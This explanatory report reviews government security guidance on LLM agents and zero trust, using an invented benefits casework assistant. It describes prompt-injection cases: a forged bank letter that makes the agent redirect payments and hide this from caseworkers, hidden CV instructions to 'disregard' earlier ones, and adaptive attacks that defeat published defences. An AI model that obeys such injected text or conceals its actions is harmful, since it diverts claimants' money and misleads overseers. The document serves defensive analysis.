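# Security principles and autonomy limits in government guidance on large language model systems

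## What the guidance covers and who issues it

Since 2024 the cyber security agencies of France, Germany, the United Kingdom, the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand have published advice on securing software that contains a large language model. They treat the model as a component that an attacker can manipulate, and they ask organisations to surround it with controls that work even when its output is wrong or hostile. The earlier texts mostly cover chatbots and document search, while the newer ones cover agents, which read incoming material, plan actions and carry them out on other computer systems without a person approving each step.

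### From language model to agent

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a very large collection of writing. It generates text piece by piece, each time calculating what is likely to come next. The text it works from is called the prompt. In a chatbot, the prompt includes the user's question and, normally, material that the application adds and the user never sees. The main addition is a system prompt, which ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), a European technical standard, defines as predefined instructions that guide the model's behaviour, such as its tone and rules.

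Everything a model uses to produce an answer must fit in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. The window holds the system prompt, the question, earlier exchanges and any attached documents as one sequence. David C points out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that current models enforce no security boundary within it. A sentence in a stranger's email can therefore work as an instruction, an attack known as prompt injection.

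A trained model has no access to an organisation's own files, so developers add retrieval. Software searches the documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt, and the model uses them to answer. *Security recommendations for a generative AI system* (2024), from the French national cyber security agency ANSSI, describes the usual arrangement, in which a database indexes the documents as vectors. These are lists of numbers used to compare texts and find related ones.

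A model on its own can only write text. To do anything else, it needs tools, which are functions outside the model that it can call, such as a database query, an email sender or a code runner. The model calls a tool by writing a request in a fixed format, with the function's name and the values to use. Ordinary code around the model, often called the harness, reads the request and runs the function. An LLM system consists of the model and its prompts, data sources, tools, filters and user interface.

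An agent is an LLM system that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by calling tools, without a person directing each step. The most detailed government text on agents is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, co-written with five other agencies and published in May 2026. It lists the parts of an agent as the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. According to the guidance, agents differ from other LLM systems in that they pursue loosely specified objectives, act autonomously and make long-term plans. Some can also create further agents to handle parts of a job.

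An agent runs in a loop. The harness gives the model a goal, a list of available tools and some starting material. The model reads all this and writes a next step, usually a tool call. The harness carries out the call and adds the result to the context window. The model then reads the longer text and writes another step, and the loop continues until the model's output signals that the task is complete or the harness stops it. Each result shapes the steps after it, which makes agents useful for tasks that nobody could script in advance. It also means that a misleading early result can misdirect every later step.

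### The casework assistant

The casework assistant is an invented example of such an agent. A public benefits agency uses it to handle claimants' emails. Its users are the agency's caseworkers, who oversee the queue and send the replies it drafts. Claimants never log in to it, but they and anyone else with the agency's email address supply much of what it reads.

It draws on three sources of data: the inbox, the case records (names, addresses, payment histories, bank details) and passages it retrieves from a handbook of benefit rules. It has four tools, which let it look up a case record, search the handbook, save a draft reply and change the bank account that receives a claimant's payments. The agency's first version does not require approval before the system changes an account.

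Suppose a claimant emails to say that she has switched banks, gives her new account number and asks when her next payment is due. The email triggers the loop. The harness combines the system prompt, the four tool descriptions and the email, and the model responds by requesting her case record. Once the record is in the context window, the model requests the handbook's rules on changes of account. It then calls the tool that updates her bank details, and finally saves a draft reply that confirms the change and gives the payment date. By the time a caseworker sees the draft, the new account number is already in the payment system.

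The worst thing the assistant could do is make the same sequence of calls in response to an email written by someone other than the claimant. The claimant's money would go to a stranger's account, she might not notice until her rent was due, and the agency's records would show a routine update by an authorised system. The assistant's other likely failures are milder. A caseworker can catch a wrong payment date in a draft before sending it, and a badly chosen handbook passage wastes a few minutes.

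### Who writes the guidance, and for whom

National technical authorities for cyber security in seven countries issue the guidance. They are Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), France's ANSSI, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and National Security Agency (NSA), the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre. ADS's *NCSC warns mistaking AI vulnerability could lead to large-scale breaches* (2025) notes that the UK's NCSC is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The UK, the US, Australia, Canada and New Zealand cooperate in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, so their joint texts are commonly called "Five Eyes guidance".

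ANSSI published the first of the main texts on 29 April 2024, for developers, administrators, IT and security managers and users. The text addresses four uses: summarising documents, retrieving information from them, chatbots and writing source code. None of these is an agent in the present sense, but ANSSI already recognised the difficulty of connecting models to other systems. Its ninth recommendation is that an AI system must not be able to execute critical actions automatically, because a model's answers vary and are sometimes false. Examples of critical actions include banking transactions, the production of public content and the creation of privileged user accounts. A change of payment account is so close to a banking transaction that the first version of the casework assistant would be unlikely to meet this recommendation.

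The German-French paper followed in August 2025. It applies zero trust to LLM systems, which means that the system checks each request and grants no access on the basis of network location or past approval. ANSSI's *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), a summary page published nine months later, lists BSI and ANSSI as authors and IT professionals as the audience. The August date comes from Privacy Daily's *French, German Watchdogs Issue Zero-Trust Guidance for LLM Design* (2025), which wrongly credits CNIL, the French data protection authority, instead of ANSSI. BSI has written a separate guide to attacks on running models. According to Security Affairs' *Germany’s BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs*, it is for companies and public authorities that operate a pre-trained model such as OpenAI's GPT, which is the position most public bodies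 are in.

The NCSC published its paper on prompt injection in December 2025. According to Mitchell (2025), in *NCSC warns AI prompt injection could drive huge UK data breaches*, the paper was aimed at developers and security professionals who were treating prompt injection as a variant of SQL injection, an older database attack for which reliable defences exist.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* followed on 1 May 2026; NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) gives the date and lists all the authoring agencies. It is written for readers in government, critical infrastructure and industry, and it divides its recommendations by role. The design recommendations are mainly for developers, and the deployment and operation recommendations are for vendors and operators. The benefits agency would be an operator, and also a developer if it built the assistant in-house. The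 Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, the second piece of advice rules out the assistant's bank-details tool, and arguably the whole assistant, because case records are sensitive however they are used. The agencies also suggest considering simpler remedies first, including abolishing a low-value process instead of automating it.

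One of the recommendations in CISA's announcement (2026) is "limiting agent autonomy", which it explains as not giving agents broad or unrestricted permissions. But access differs from autonomy, because an agent with narrow permissions may still use them without asking anyone, as the casework assistant does when it changes an account number.

The NCSC has since issued a shorter document summarising the joint text. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the document's bluntest advice is not to deploy any agent whose behaviour the organisation cannot understand, monitor and contain. On 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models had carried out unsanctioned or unintended activity, the NCSC added interim practical advice. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the NCSC asks organisations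 to first assess how much autonomy a system needs, and warns them not to rely solely on safeguards built into the model or the agent framework. The NCSC was then still working on formal guidance, which it said would replace the interim text.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *ASD releases new guidance on the agentic AI harnesses* announces guidance on how the harness, the code around the model, affects security, governance and operational risk. The NCSC has also written about agents that defenders might use. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* describes a framework for estimating how risky a defensive action is, so that organisations can automate the least risky actions first. These often consist of advising a person, with no direct effect on a system. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, conceded that more research is needed on how to prove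 that "low risk" actions really are low risk. This difficulty also affects the May guidance, which bases much of its advice on the distinction between low-risk actions and riskier ones.

### Five classes of risk

The May 2026 guidance sorts the risks of agents into five classes and illustrates each with a scenario.

| Class | What goes wrong | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent holds more access than its task needs, or an attacker takes over its identity | An attacker compromises a minor tool in a procurement agent's workflow, then alters contracts and approves payments |
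| Design and configuration | Set-up choices leave gaps, such as unvetted components or permission checks that run only at start-up | A customer-support agent relies on stored approvals, and an attacker moves on to the agents for billing and refunds |
| Behaviour | The agent acts in ways its designers did not intend, through a misread goal, a shortcut or manipulation | An agent that installs security patches also deletes firewall logs, because an insider's prompt asks for both |
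| Structure | Faults spread through the connections between agents, tools and outside components | Agents hand tasks back and forth until resources run short, accept each other's false outputs and select a malicious tool |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish why an action happened or who answers for it | Several agents jointly approve a payment in error, and scattered logs hide where the mistake arose |

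The scenarios are hypothetical and name no organisations or dates. They show how a failure could unfold but do not indicate how often failures happen. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also do not rank the five classes or estimate their likelihood, though they call privilege a key concern because an agent's access determines how much harm it can do.

The classes also overlap, as the procurement agent shows. The organisation gave it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts to reduce friction, and reviewed the permissions only once, at deployment, which is as much a configuration error as a privilege problem. Other agents came to trust its outputs, which is a structural problem. When the attacker acts through it, the audit logs look legitimate because they carry a trusted identity, which is an accountability problem. The guidance calls this pattern a confused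 deputy, meaning a privileged program that a less privileged party induces to misuse its privileges.

The same risk classes apply to the casework assistant. It can write to the payment system, although most emails do not require this (privilege). The agency connected the bank-details tool without an approval step (design and configuration). The model may mistake an impostor's email for a genuine request, or follow an instruction hidden in an attachment (behaviour). Structural risk is smaller because there is one agent with four tools, but it would grow if a second agent began to act on the assistant's updates. Accountability depends on whether the agency's logs would let an investigator trace a changed account number back to the email that prompted it. The classes are more useful as a checklist for one system than as a way of classifying incidents afterwards.

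### Advice, standards and binding rules

All the texts in this chronology are advice, even though ANSSI writes that things "must" be done. ANSSI provides its recommendations "as is", states that it cannot guarantee their direct application to a given system, and asks an organisation's own IT managers to validate them first. The May 2026 guidance ends with a notice that the material is general and is not legal advice, and the agencies accept no liability for losses from relying on it. Departing from such texts does not in itself break the law, although after an incident an organisation may have to explain why it ignored its own government's experts.

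A technical standard is more formal and sets out requirements in fixed language, so that an organisation can claim to meet them and others can check the claim. The most relevant one here is ETSI EN 304 223, "Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems". techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces it to guidelines from the NCSC and CISA and to a UK government code of practice. One definition in the standard still refers to "the voluntary Code". ETSI (2025) first issued the text in April 2025 as a technical specification, with 13 principles across five phases of a system's life, from design to disposal.

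The full European Standard, version 2.1.1, dates from 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting national standards. EVS's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), the Estonian catalogue entry, shows it as valid from 31 December 2025, and iTeh Standards' *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026) records its publication as a national standard in Slovenia on 6 January 2026. National adoption makes it an official standard in both countries but does not make it compulsory. The Estonian entry lists "None" under related directives or regulations.

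In the standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Operators shall log system and user actions, for example, but analysing the logs is only recommended. Developers and operators should build in the means for human oversight, and if they rely on it to control a risk, they shall support it with technical measures. An AI system shall have only the permissions on other systems that its function requires, a rule that applies directly to the casework assistant. No provision mentions agents by name. Infosecurity Magazine presents the NCSC's list of good practice for agents as coming from this standard, but the list includes measures that are not in the provisions, such as temporary credentials.

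The American counterpart is unfinished. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls for information systems. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an overlay adapts this catalogue to a particular kind of technology by selecting controls, modifying them for special risks, adding guidance and filling in values that the catalogue leaves open. NIST published a concept paper for AI overlays in August 2025 and proposed five use cases, including one for single agents, which would cover the casework assistant, and one for systems of several agents. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the only draft overlay so far is an annotated outline from January 2026 for predictive AI, which forecasts outcomes from past data, so there is no overlay for agents yet.

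The project's title, however, is subject to a binding rule. NIST called it "Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems" until 20 October 2026, when it changed the name because an executive order of 29 September directs federal departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Similarly, a boxed warning in ANSSI's advice on hosting reminds French public administrations of a rule they must apply under a government circular on cloud services.

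The main binding text for AI systems in the European Union is the AI Act, a 2024 regulation that, among other things, requires human oversight of certain high-risk systems. ETSI notes that its "System Operators" can count as deployers under the Act, and also as providers if they modify the system. A benefits agency in the EU that adapted an assistant it had bought could therefore be both, and its legal duties would apply whether or not it followed the guidance.

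## Why the guidance assumes the model can be misled

The agencies base their advice on the assumption that anyone who can put text in front of a language model may be able to steer what it does. This has been called prompt injection since 2022. David C, the technical director who wrote the NCSC's December 2025 paper, traces the weakness to how developers combine their own instructions and untrusted material in a single prompt, then treat the model's answer as if a firm boundary had separated the two. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software flaws, ranks prompt injection first among the attacks that builders of LLM systems should consider.

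### Prompt injection and its neighbours

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions into the system, as when a visitor to a public chatbot tells it to ignore its rules and print its system prompt. In an indirect injection, the attacker has no access to the system and leaves the instructions somewhere the system will read them.

The NCSC paper illustrates indirect prompt injection with a recruitment tool. The developer writes a prompt telling the model to score whether a CV meets the employer's requirements, and the software adds each candidate's CV to that prompt. One candidate hides text in their CV that instructs the model to disregard its earlier instructions and approve the CV for interview. A recruiter would miss this text, but the software extracts it with the rest of the CV. If the model complies, it has treated the candidate's data as an instruction.

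The casework assistant is open to the same attack through its inbox. Suppose someone sends an email in a claimant's name and attaches a PDF that looks like a letter from her bank. The sender asks only when the next payment is due, but the PDF contains a paragraph, formatted like an internal procedure, with an instruction for whoever handles the case to replace the account number on file with a new one. The harness extracts this text and adds it to the context window after the system prompt and the email. If the model follows the instruction, it looks up the case record, calls the tool that changes the account and drafts a polite reply about the payment date. The draft doesn't mention the bank account, so the caseworker who checks it can't learn of the change from it.

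In one respect the agency's problem is harder than the recruiter's. Nothing in a CV should count as an instruction, so a perfect separation of instructions from data would protect the recruitment tool. But emails to a benefits agency contain many legitimate requests that the assistant is meant to act on. An impostor could write in the claimant's name that she has changed banks, without hiding any text or imitating a procedure. A model that acted on this email would make the same mistake a hurried clerk might. Better handling of instructions would not prevent it, because the agency has no proof of who sent the email.

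Prompt injection is easy to confuse with jailbreaking. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish them by whose intentions the attacker defeats. In a jailbreak, the user works against the model's developer, usually to obtain content that would harm the public. In a prompt injection, a third party works against the user, for example to steal private data, delete files or send unauthorised emails. This definition fits indirect injection best. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user, and the distinction is less clear because the attacker may be trying to get around the application's rules, the model developer's rules or both.

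In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with a model's training data, and the resulting fault stays in the model for everyone who uses it. Prompt injection does not change the model, and its effect lasts only while the injected text remains in the context window or in a memory from which the harness can reload it.

A model can make ordinary errors, such as putting a wrong payment date in a draft, without an attacker, and agents can take harmful actions that nobody tried to induce. The agency can estimate how often such errors occur by checking a sample of past cases. A sample is much less useful for estimating the risk of prompt injection, because an attacker looks for the rare input that makes the model fail and then reuses it.

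### The comparison with SQL injection

Most applications query their databases in a language called SQL. A web page might let a caseworker search for a claimant by surname, and careless code would paste whatever the caseworker types into an SQL query. Someone who types a fragment of SQL instead of a surname can then change what the query does. The attack is nearly 30 years old, and in bad cases it has let outsiders read or alter the whole database behind a website. It closely resembles the CV trick, and David C thinks the resemblance is dangerous because it leads people to expect a similar fix.

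His argument starts with how a database works. Instructions are things the database engine does, and data is what it stores or uses in a query. The engine processes them differently, which lets programmers enforce the separation between them.

They enforce it with parameterised queries. The application sends the database a fixed command with a gap in it, roughly "find the claimant whose surname is ___", and supplies the surname separately. The command is already set when the surname arrives, so the database can only compare whatever the caseworker typed with the surnames on file. This protection holds for every possible input.

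A language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data for a developer to enforce. It predicts the next token, or piece of text, and it receives the agency's system prompt, the claimant's email and the paragraph in the attachment all as tokens. A developer can write "the following is only data" above the attachment, but that sentence is also made of tokens and influences the prediction in the same way as the rest. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be.

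### The confused deputy

He proposes a different comparison, the confused deputy, which is the pattern in the May 2026 guidance's procurement scenario. A confused deputy is a program that uses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. For example, a backup program on a shared office computer has permission to write to any file. A trainee who isn't allowed to change the payroll file asks the program to save a backup under that file's name, and the program overwrites the payroll. The remedy is for ordinary code to check, before the program writes to a file, whether the person making the request could have written to it.

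The casework assistant is in a similar position, because a stranger who cannot change bank accounts can mislead the assistant into changing one. The backup program's remedy is difficult to apply here. That program receives one request from one identifiable person, whose rights it can look up. A model's tool call results from everything in the context window at once, and the call does not record whether the system prompt or a paragraph in an attachment prompted it.

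For this reason David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". He argues that developers can fix the classical flaw, but with a language model they can only make an attack less likely and limit its consequences. One proposal he relays is to lower the system's privileges to those of whoever supplied the text it is processing. This applies the old remedy to the whole system, so nobody has to work out which words caused which call.

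### Does the conclusion follow?

By this argument, language models have no built-in boundary between instructions and data, but that doesn't rule out training one into them. "Predicting the next token" describes what a model produces and doesn't settle what it can learn to take into account when producing it. For example, models have no built-in boundary between French and English either, yet they rarely switch between the two mid-sentence.

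Model developers can therefore try to train models to rank instructions by showing them many cases in which an application developer's instruction conflicts with text in a document, and rewarding them for following the developer. This protects every application built on the model, including those whose developers have never heard of prompt injection, and it costs the benefits agency nothing. A trained model can also respond to the meaning of a passage, whereas a filter that looks for suspicious phrases will miss a rewording.

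However, the analogy with French is weaker when someone is attacking the model. Few people have a reason to search for a sentence that makes a model switch languages, but many would search for one that redirects a payment. A programmer can establish that a parameterised query is safe by examining how the database handles commands. When a model has learned a boundary from examples, the only evidence that it holds comes from inputs people have already tried, and an attacker can try others.

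This is close to the NCSC's reply. David C groups training with two other lines of research, detecting attacks and marking which parts of a prompt are data. He says that all three try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not make one. He accepts that some of these techniques make attacks harder and recommends using them, but he warns about products whose sellers claim to "stop" prompt injection.

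He writes at one point that total mitigation may never come, and at another that he would argue the risk "can't be mitigated". His premises support only the first, weaker claim. Nobody has a guaranteed fix for current models, but a future architecture might change that. Code outside the model can already provide a dependable boundary by restricting what the tools will do, whatever the model writes, and most of the guidance is about this kind of boundary. Experiments are needed to find out how well a boundary trained into the model holds.

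### Attacks on published defences

The NCSC paper links to one such experiment, a 2025 study by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zürich and other organisations. They attacked 12 recently published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded.

Nasr and colleagues thought the earlier tests were too easy. Many had used a fixed list of old attacks, or an automated method not adjusted to the defence being tested. The new study used adaptive attackers, who adjust their approach to the defence and have plenty of computing power. The researchers chose the method they thought most likely to work against each defence, and also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. The attack success rate rose above 90% for most of the 12 defences.

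The result that bears most directly on trained boundaries is for MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions. A standard set of fixed attacks succeeded against it only 2% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Adaptive attacks also succeeded more than 95% of the time against two defences that rely on the wording or layout of the prompt, where fixed attacks had succeeded as little as about 1% of the time. Of four detectors that screen text for attacks, three failed more than 90% of the time and the fourth failed 71% of the time. Another defence, MELON, depends partly on attackers not knowing how it works. Attackers who didn't know succeeded in 76% of attempts, and those who did succeeded in 95%.

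These figures show that determined attackers can defeat the defences, but not how often an ordinary fraudster would. Nasr and colleagues say they were not trying to measure how difficult the defences were to defeat. Some of their automated attackers received information that an outsider would lack, such as a detector's confidence score after each attempt, whereas somebody emailing the benefits agency would get a reply at most. But the human participants had only limited information and feedback, and collectively they succeeded in every case the researchers evaluated. On a selected subset where the study compared the two, one automated method succeeded 69% of the time and the people collectively succeeded 100% of the time.

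Nasr and colleagues leave open the possibility that better training could help. They note that in image recognition, training against attacks has given meaningful protection only when developers kept generating new attacks against the model as it learned, and only against the kinds of attack they used. Collecting more old attacks may not help. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes research from November 2026 in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and a large collection could be one attack repeated many times.

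### Injection rates for 2026 models

The best models of 2026 resist injection much better than the defences in the 2025 study did, at least in published tests. Many of the figures come from a benchmark run by Gray Swan, an AI safety company, which measures how often an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety report published with the model in July, includes results from this benchmark, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes them. A single attack on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, down from 0.5% for the previous version, Opus 4.8.

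In December, Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its results. The newer figures in the table below come from two news reports on the launch, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

| Published | Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
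| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| July 2026 | Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 2.3% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.5% |
| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64.7% |
| December 2026 | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | 94.3% |

The July and December figures may not be comparable, because by December Gray Swan was publishing results from version 2.0 of the benchmark. The range within each month is more informative. According to iAfrica, open-weight models, which an organisation can download and run on its own computers, were generally more vulnerable than closed ones. A public body that hosts its own model to keep case records in-house could therefore have much weaker protection against injection.

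The attackers adapted their text, though apparently not to the model under test. Gray Swan collects attacks through public competitions, where participants can revise their text until something works, and then runs a private set of tasks on each new model. In one three-week competition, it recorded more than 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models, in scenarios that included email assistants. About 3% succeeded, meaning that they made the agent carry out a harmful action and hide it from the user, as in the polite draft about a payment date.

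Anthropic has run tests in which the attacker adapts to the model. In a browser test from late 2025, it gave an automated attacker 100 attempts in each environment. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time without additional safeguards and 1.4% of the time with the company's newest ones. The Opus 5 system card reports no successful attacks across 129 browser scenarios, which led to The Decoder's headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. This is a good result, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, it would be statistically compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%.

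How often attacks succeed also depends heavily on what the model is connected to. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The benefits agency could not assume that a rate from a coding or browser test applied to an inbox.

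### The risk that remains

Suppose the best rate in the table did apply, and a group of fraudsters targets 1,000 claimants, sending up to 15 emails about each. At 2.0%, they would divert the payments of about 20 people, compared with about 940 for the most vulnerable model. Choosing a better model is worthwhile, but 20 people losing their benefits is still a serious failure. The real number could be higher, because every email goes to the same assistant with the same system prompt, and a text that works once may well work again.

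Some developers share the NCSC's doubt that prompt injection can be fully solved. The Decoder notes that OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that it may never be. David C therefore advises designers to plan for the worst case by asking what would happen if an attacker had direct access to any tool the model can call. He also fears a repeat of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on databases but most of them had not yet protected themselves. It took a decade of compromises and data leaks to establish better habits.

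His question for the casework assistant is whether the agency would let anyone who has its email address change a claimant's bank account. It clearly would not. It might accept that a stranger can influence the wording of a draft, since a caseworker reads every draft before sending it. The NCSC concludes that a system whose security cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. That is a reason for the agency to take the bank-details tool away from the assistant, or to put a control outside the model between the assistant and the tool.

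## Zero trust and where it falls short for language models

The German-French paper of August 2025 bases its advice on zero trust, an approach that security specialists first developed for ordinary computer networks. Under zero trust, each request for access has to be justified by evidence about who is asking and what they need. This limits what a misled agent can reach, but it does much less to stop an agent from misusing access it is supposed to have.

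### From the castle wall to the single request

Under the older approach, perimeter security, an organisation divides its network into zones, puts firewalls between them, and trusts whatever is inside the innermost zone. BSI's *Positionspapier Zero Trust 2023* (2023) compares this to a castle, whose layered defences and guarded gates made the interior hard to reach. Because staff feel safe inside the perimeter, they often put few safeguards there, and BSI warns that an attacker who compromises a single workstation frequently goes on to compromise everything with fairly little effort.

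The Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security chiefs, was discussing the problem by 2003, and John Kindervag, an analyst at Forrester, popularised the name "zero trust" in 2010. Many organisations have still not made the change. In its outline for a federal zero trust architecture, *Eckpunkte einer Zero-Trust-IT-Sicherheitsarchitektur des Bundes*, the German government concedes that its own computer systems still follow the perimeter model and usually do not apply least privilege consistently.

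*Zero Trust Architecture* (NIST SP 800-207; Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), the standard American reference, defines zero trust as a set of ideas for making "accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that the organisation regards as compromised. Because an attacker may already be inside the network, a request from an office computer deserves no more trust than one from a café. An earlier approval is weak evidence about a new request, since an attacker may have broken in after it was given. Every user and program should have only the access its task needs, because any of them could be under an attacker's control. BSI's definition is similar, and adds that users, devices and systems must earn trust again each time they communicate.

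Rose and colleagues illustrate the difference with an airport. Passengers go through one security check, after which everyone in the boarding area counts as safe. Zero trust shrinks the boarding area as far as possible by moving the check closer to what it protects. In the extreme case, a guard would stand at every aircraft door.

People often use "zero trust" interchangeably with "defence in depth" and "secure by design". Defence in depth means having several overlapping safeguards, so that the failure of one does not expose everything. A system can have many such safeguards and still lack zero trust if anyone who gets past them has unrestricted access. Secure by design means that a product's maker builds security in from the start instead of leaving customers to add it. Unlike zero trust, it does not specify how the product should grant access. The Australian Signals Directorate and its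 partners treat defence in depth and secure by design as established principles that apply to AI systems, but mention zero trust more briefly, as one of several frameworks an organisation might use.

NKCS's *BSI Zero Trust position paper published*, an official English summary, describes zero trust as a long-term project that permanently requires a lot of money and staff. Zero trust mainly protects the confidentiality and integrity of data, and BSI accepts that availability may suffer. In a benefits agency, for example, a wrongly refused request could delay a payment.

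### The path of one request

Suppose a caseworker opens a claimant's record from an agency laptop. In one common arrangement that Rose and colleagues describe, a small program on the laptop intercepts the request and forwards it to the policy decision point, which decides whether to allow it. The policy decision point consists of a policy engine, which makes the decision, and a policy administrator, which carries it out.

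The engine considers the caseworker's identity and privileges, the state of the laptop (including whether it has the latest security updates), the conditions attached to the case records, and reports of current attacks. It may require the request to meet every condition, or it may calculate a score and compare it with a threshold. It then logs its decision. If the engine approves the request, the administrator sends connection details, such as a session key, to the laptop and to a gateway directly in front of the records. The gateway, which is a policy enforcement point, opens an encrypted connection and closes it when the work is finished, the time runs out or a security alert arrives.

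These components communicate on a channel that ordinary programs cannot reach, so malicious software on the laptop cannot directly change a refusal. The arrangement also concentrates risk, because an administrator who misconfigures the policy engine can disrupt the whole organisation, and an attacker who takes the decision point offline can stop everyone from opening records.

The casework assistant's tool calls can follow the same path. The model writes a request to change an account, the harness passes it on, and an enforcement point in front of the payment system holds it until the decision point approves or denies it. The model cannot make the change itself, however confidently it words the request. This works only if the harness has no other route to the payment system.

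NIST's text is less strict about how often to check access than its definition suggests. Under one of its seven basic tenets, access is granted per session, and the evaluation may have taken place only "sometime recently", although another tenet calls for continual re-evaluation. Checking once per session is reasonable when a person opens a file, but an agent may make dozens of calls in a session and read text from a stranger partway through. The May 2026 guidance is stricter and recommends that a central policy decision point verify identity and authorisation for each request.

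### What a check on each request would stop

One of the guidance's scenarios shows why. An organisation uses an agent to sort customer support tickets and retrieve account information through internal tools. It adds a scheduling component from another company without properly reviewing the component's privileges, and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker compromises the component and can call sensitive account-management functions because the agent still relies on the approvals it stored at start-up. The agent is poorly isolated from the billing and refund agents, so the attacker moves on to them, gains access to data and manipulates payments.

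With a policy decision point, every call to an account-management function would need a new decision. If the policy allowed the ticket agent to read accounts but not change them, the attempt to change one would fail. Enforcement points in front of the billing and refund tools could refuse requests from a component that had no reason to use them. Once staff discovered the compromise, they could cut off the component by changing a rule, which would apply to its next call. By contrast, stored approvals might have remained in force until somebody restarted the system.

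Frequent checking would achieve little unless the rules were also narrow. The organisation in the scenario granted broad access, and if its policy did the same, the decision point would check each of the attacker's calls and allow it.

Even narrow access rules leave an attacker whatever access the agent needs for its job. An agent that answers support tickets must be able to read customers' accounts, so anyone who controls it can read them too, and can make each read look like part of answering a ticket.

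### A valid request with a hostile cause

This remaining access is the main difficulty in applying zero trust to language models. If the model follows the instruction in the forged bank letter, its tool call reaches the enforcement point with valid credentials. The assistant's code is unmodified, its server has every security update, and the call comes during normal working hours. The policy lists the bank-details tool among the assistant's permissions because the agency wanted it to change accounts. The decision point evaluates all these facts correctly and allows the call.

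Rose and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that an attacker with valid credentials may still reach whatever the account is allowed to access. They also warned that an attacker could in theory trick software that manages network security into performing a task on the attacker's behalf, which is another example of the confused deputy problem. They treated this as one of several threats to the administration of a zero trust network, but for an agent that reads incoming email, it affects the agent's main task.

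The usual remedies for a stolen account do not work well for a hijacked assistant. Asking for a second proof of identity does not help, because the attacker is directing the real assistant, which can supply any proof it normally supplies. Scanning the server is unlikely to help either. A scan might find the malicious software that is usually on a hijacked laptop, but the only thing wrong with the assistant is a paragraph in its context window, which may be gone by the time it opens the next email.

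Looking at patterns of behaviour is more promising. Rose and colleagues prefer a policy engine that considers a user's recent history, and give the example of a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day and suddenly opens more than 100. A fraudster who redirected hundreds of payments in a morning would probably trigger an alert, but one who redirected two on a day when the assistant legitimately changed 30 accounts probably would not. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners compare a compromised agent to an insider threat because it can use its legitimate access while appearing to work normally.

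Identity-based checks protect data the agent has no right to see. If the assistant cannot open personnel files, no email can make it disclose them. But the checks give no such protection to the records and tools it needs for its work, which are what the fraudster wants. Some advocates of zero trust claim more for it than this. In TechRadar's *Zero Trust*, the chief executive of Xage Security, who has a commercial interest in the question, argues that only identity-based authorisation and enforcement can make complex AI interactions secure.

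The decision point could base its decisions on better evidence. *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles*, from the security consultancy NCC Group, proposes that the functions available to a model should change with the nature of the data it has been given. For example, the assistant could lose the ability to change accounts once text from outside the agency has entered its context window. Ordinary code can enforce this rule without having to recognise an attack. But almost every task the assistant performs begins with an outside email, so the rule would almost always prevent it from changing accounts.

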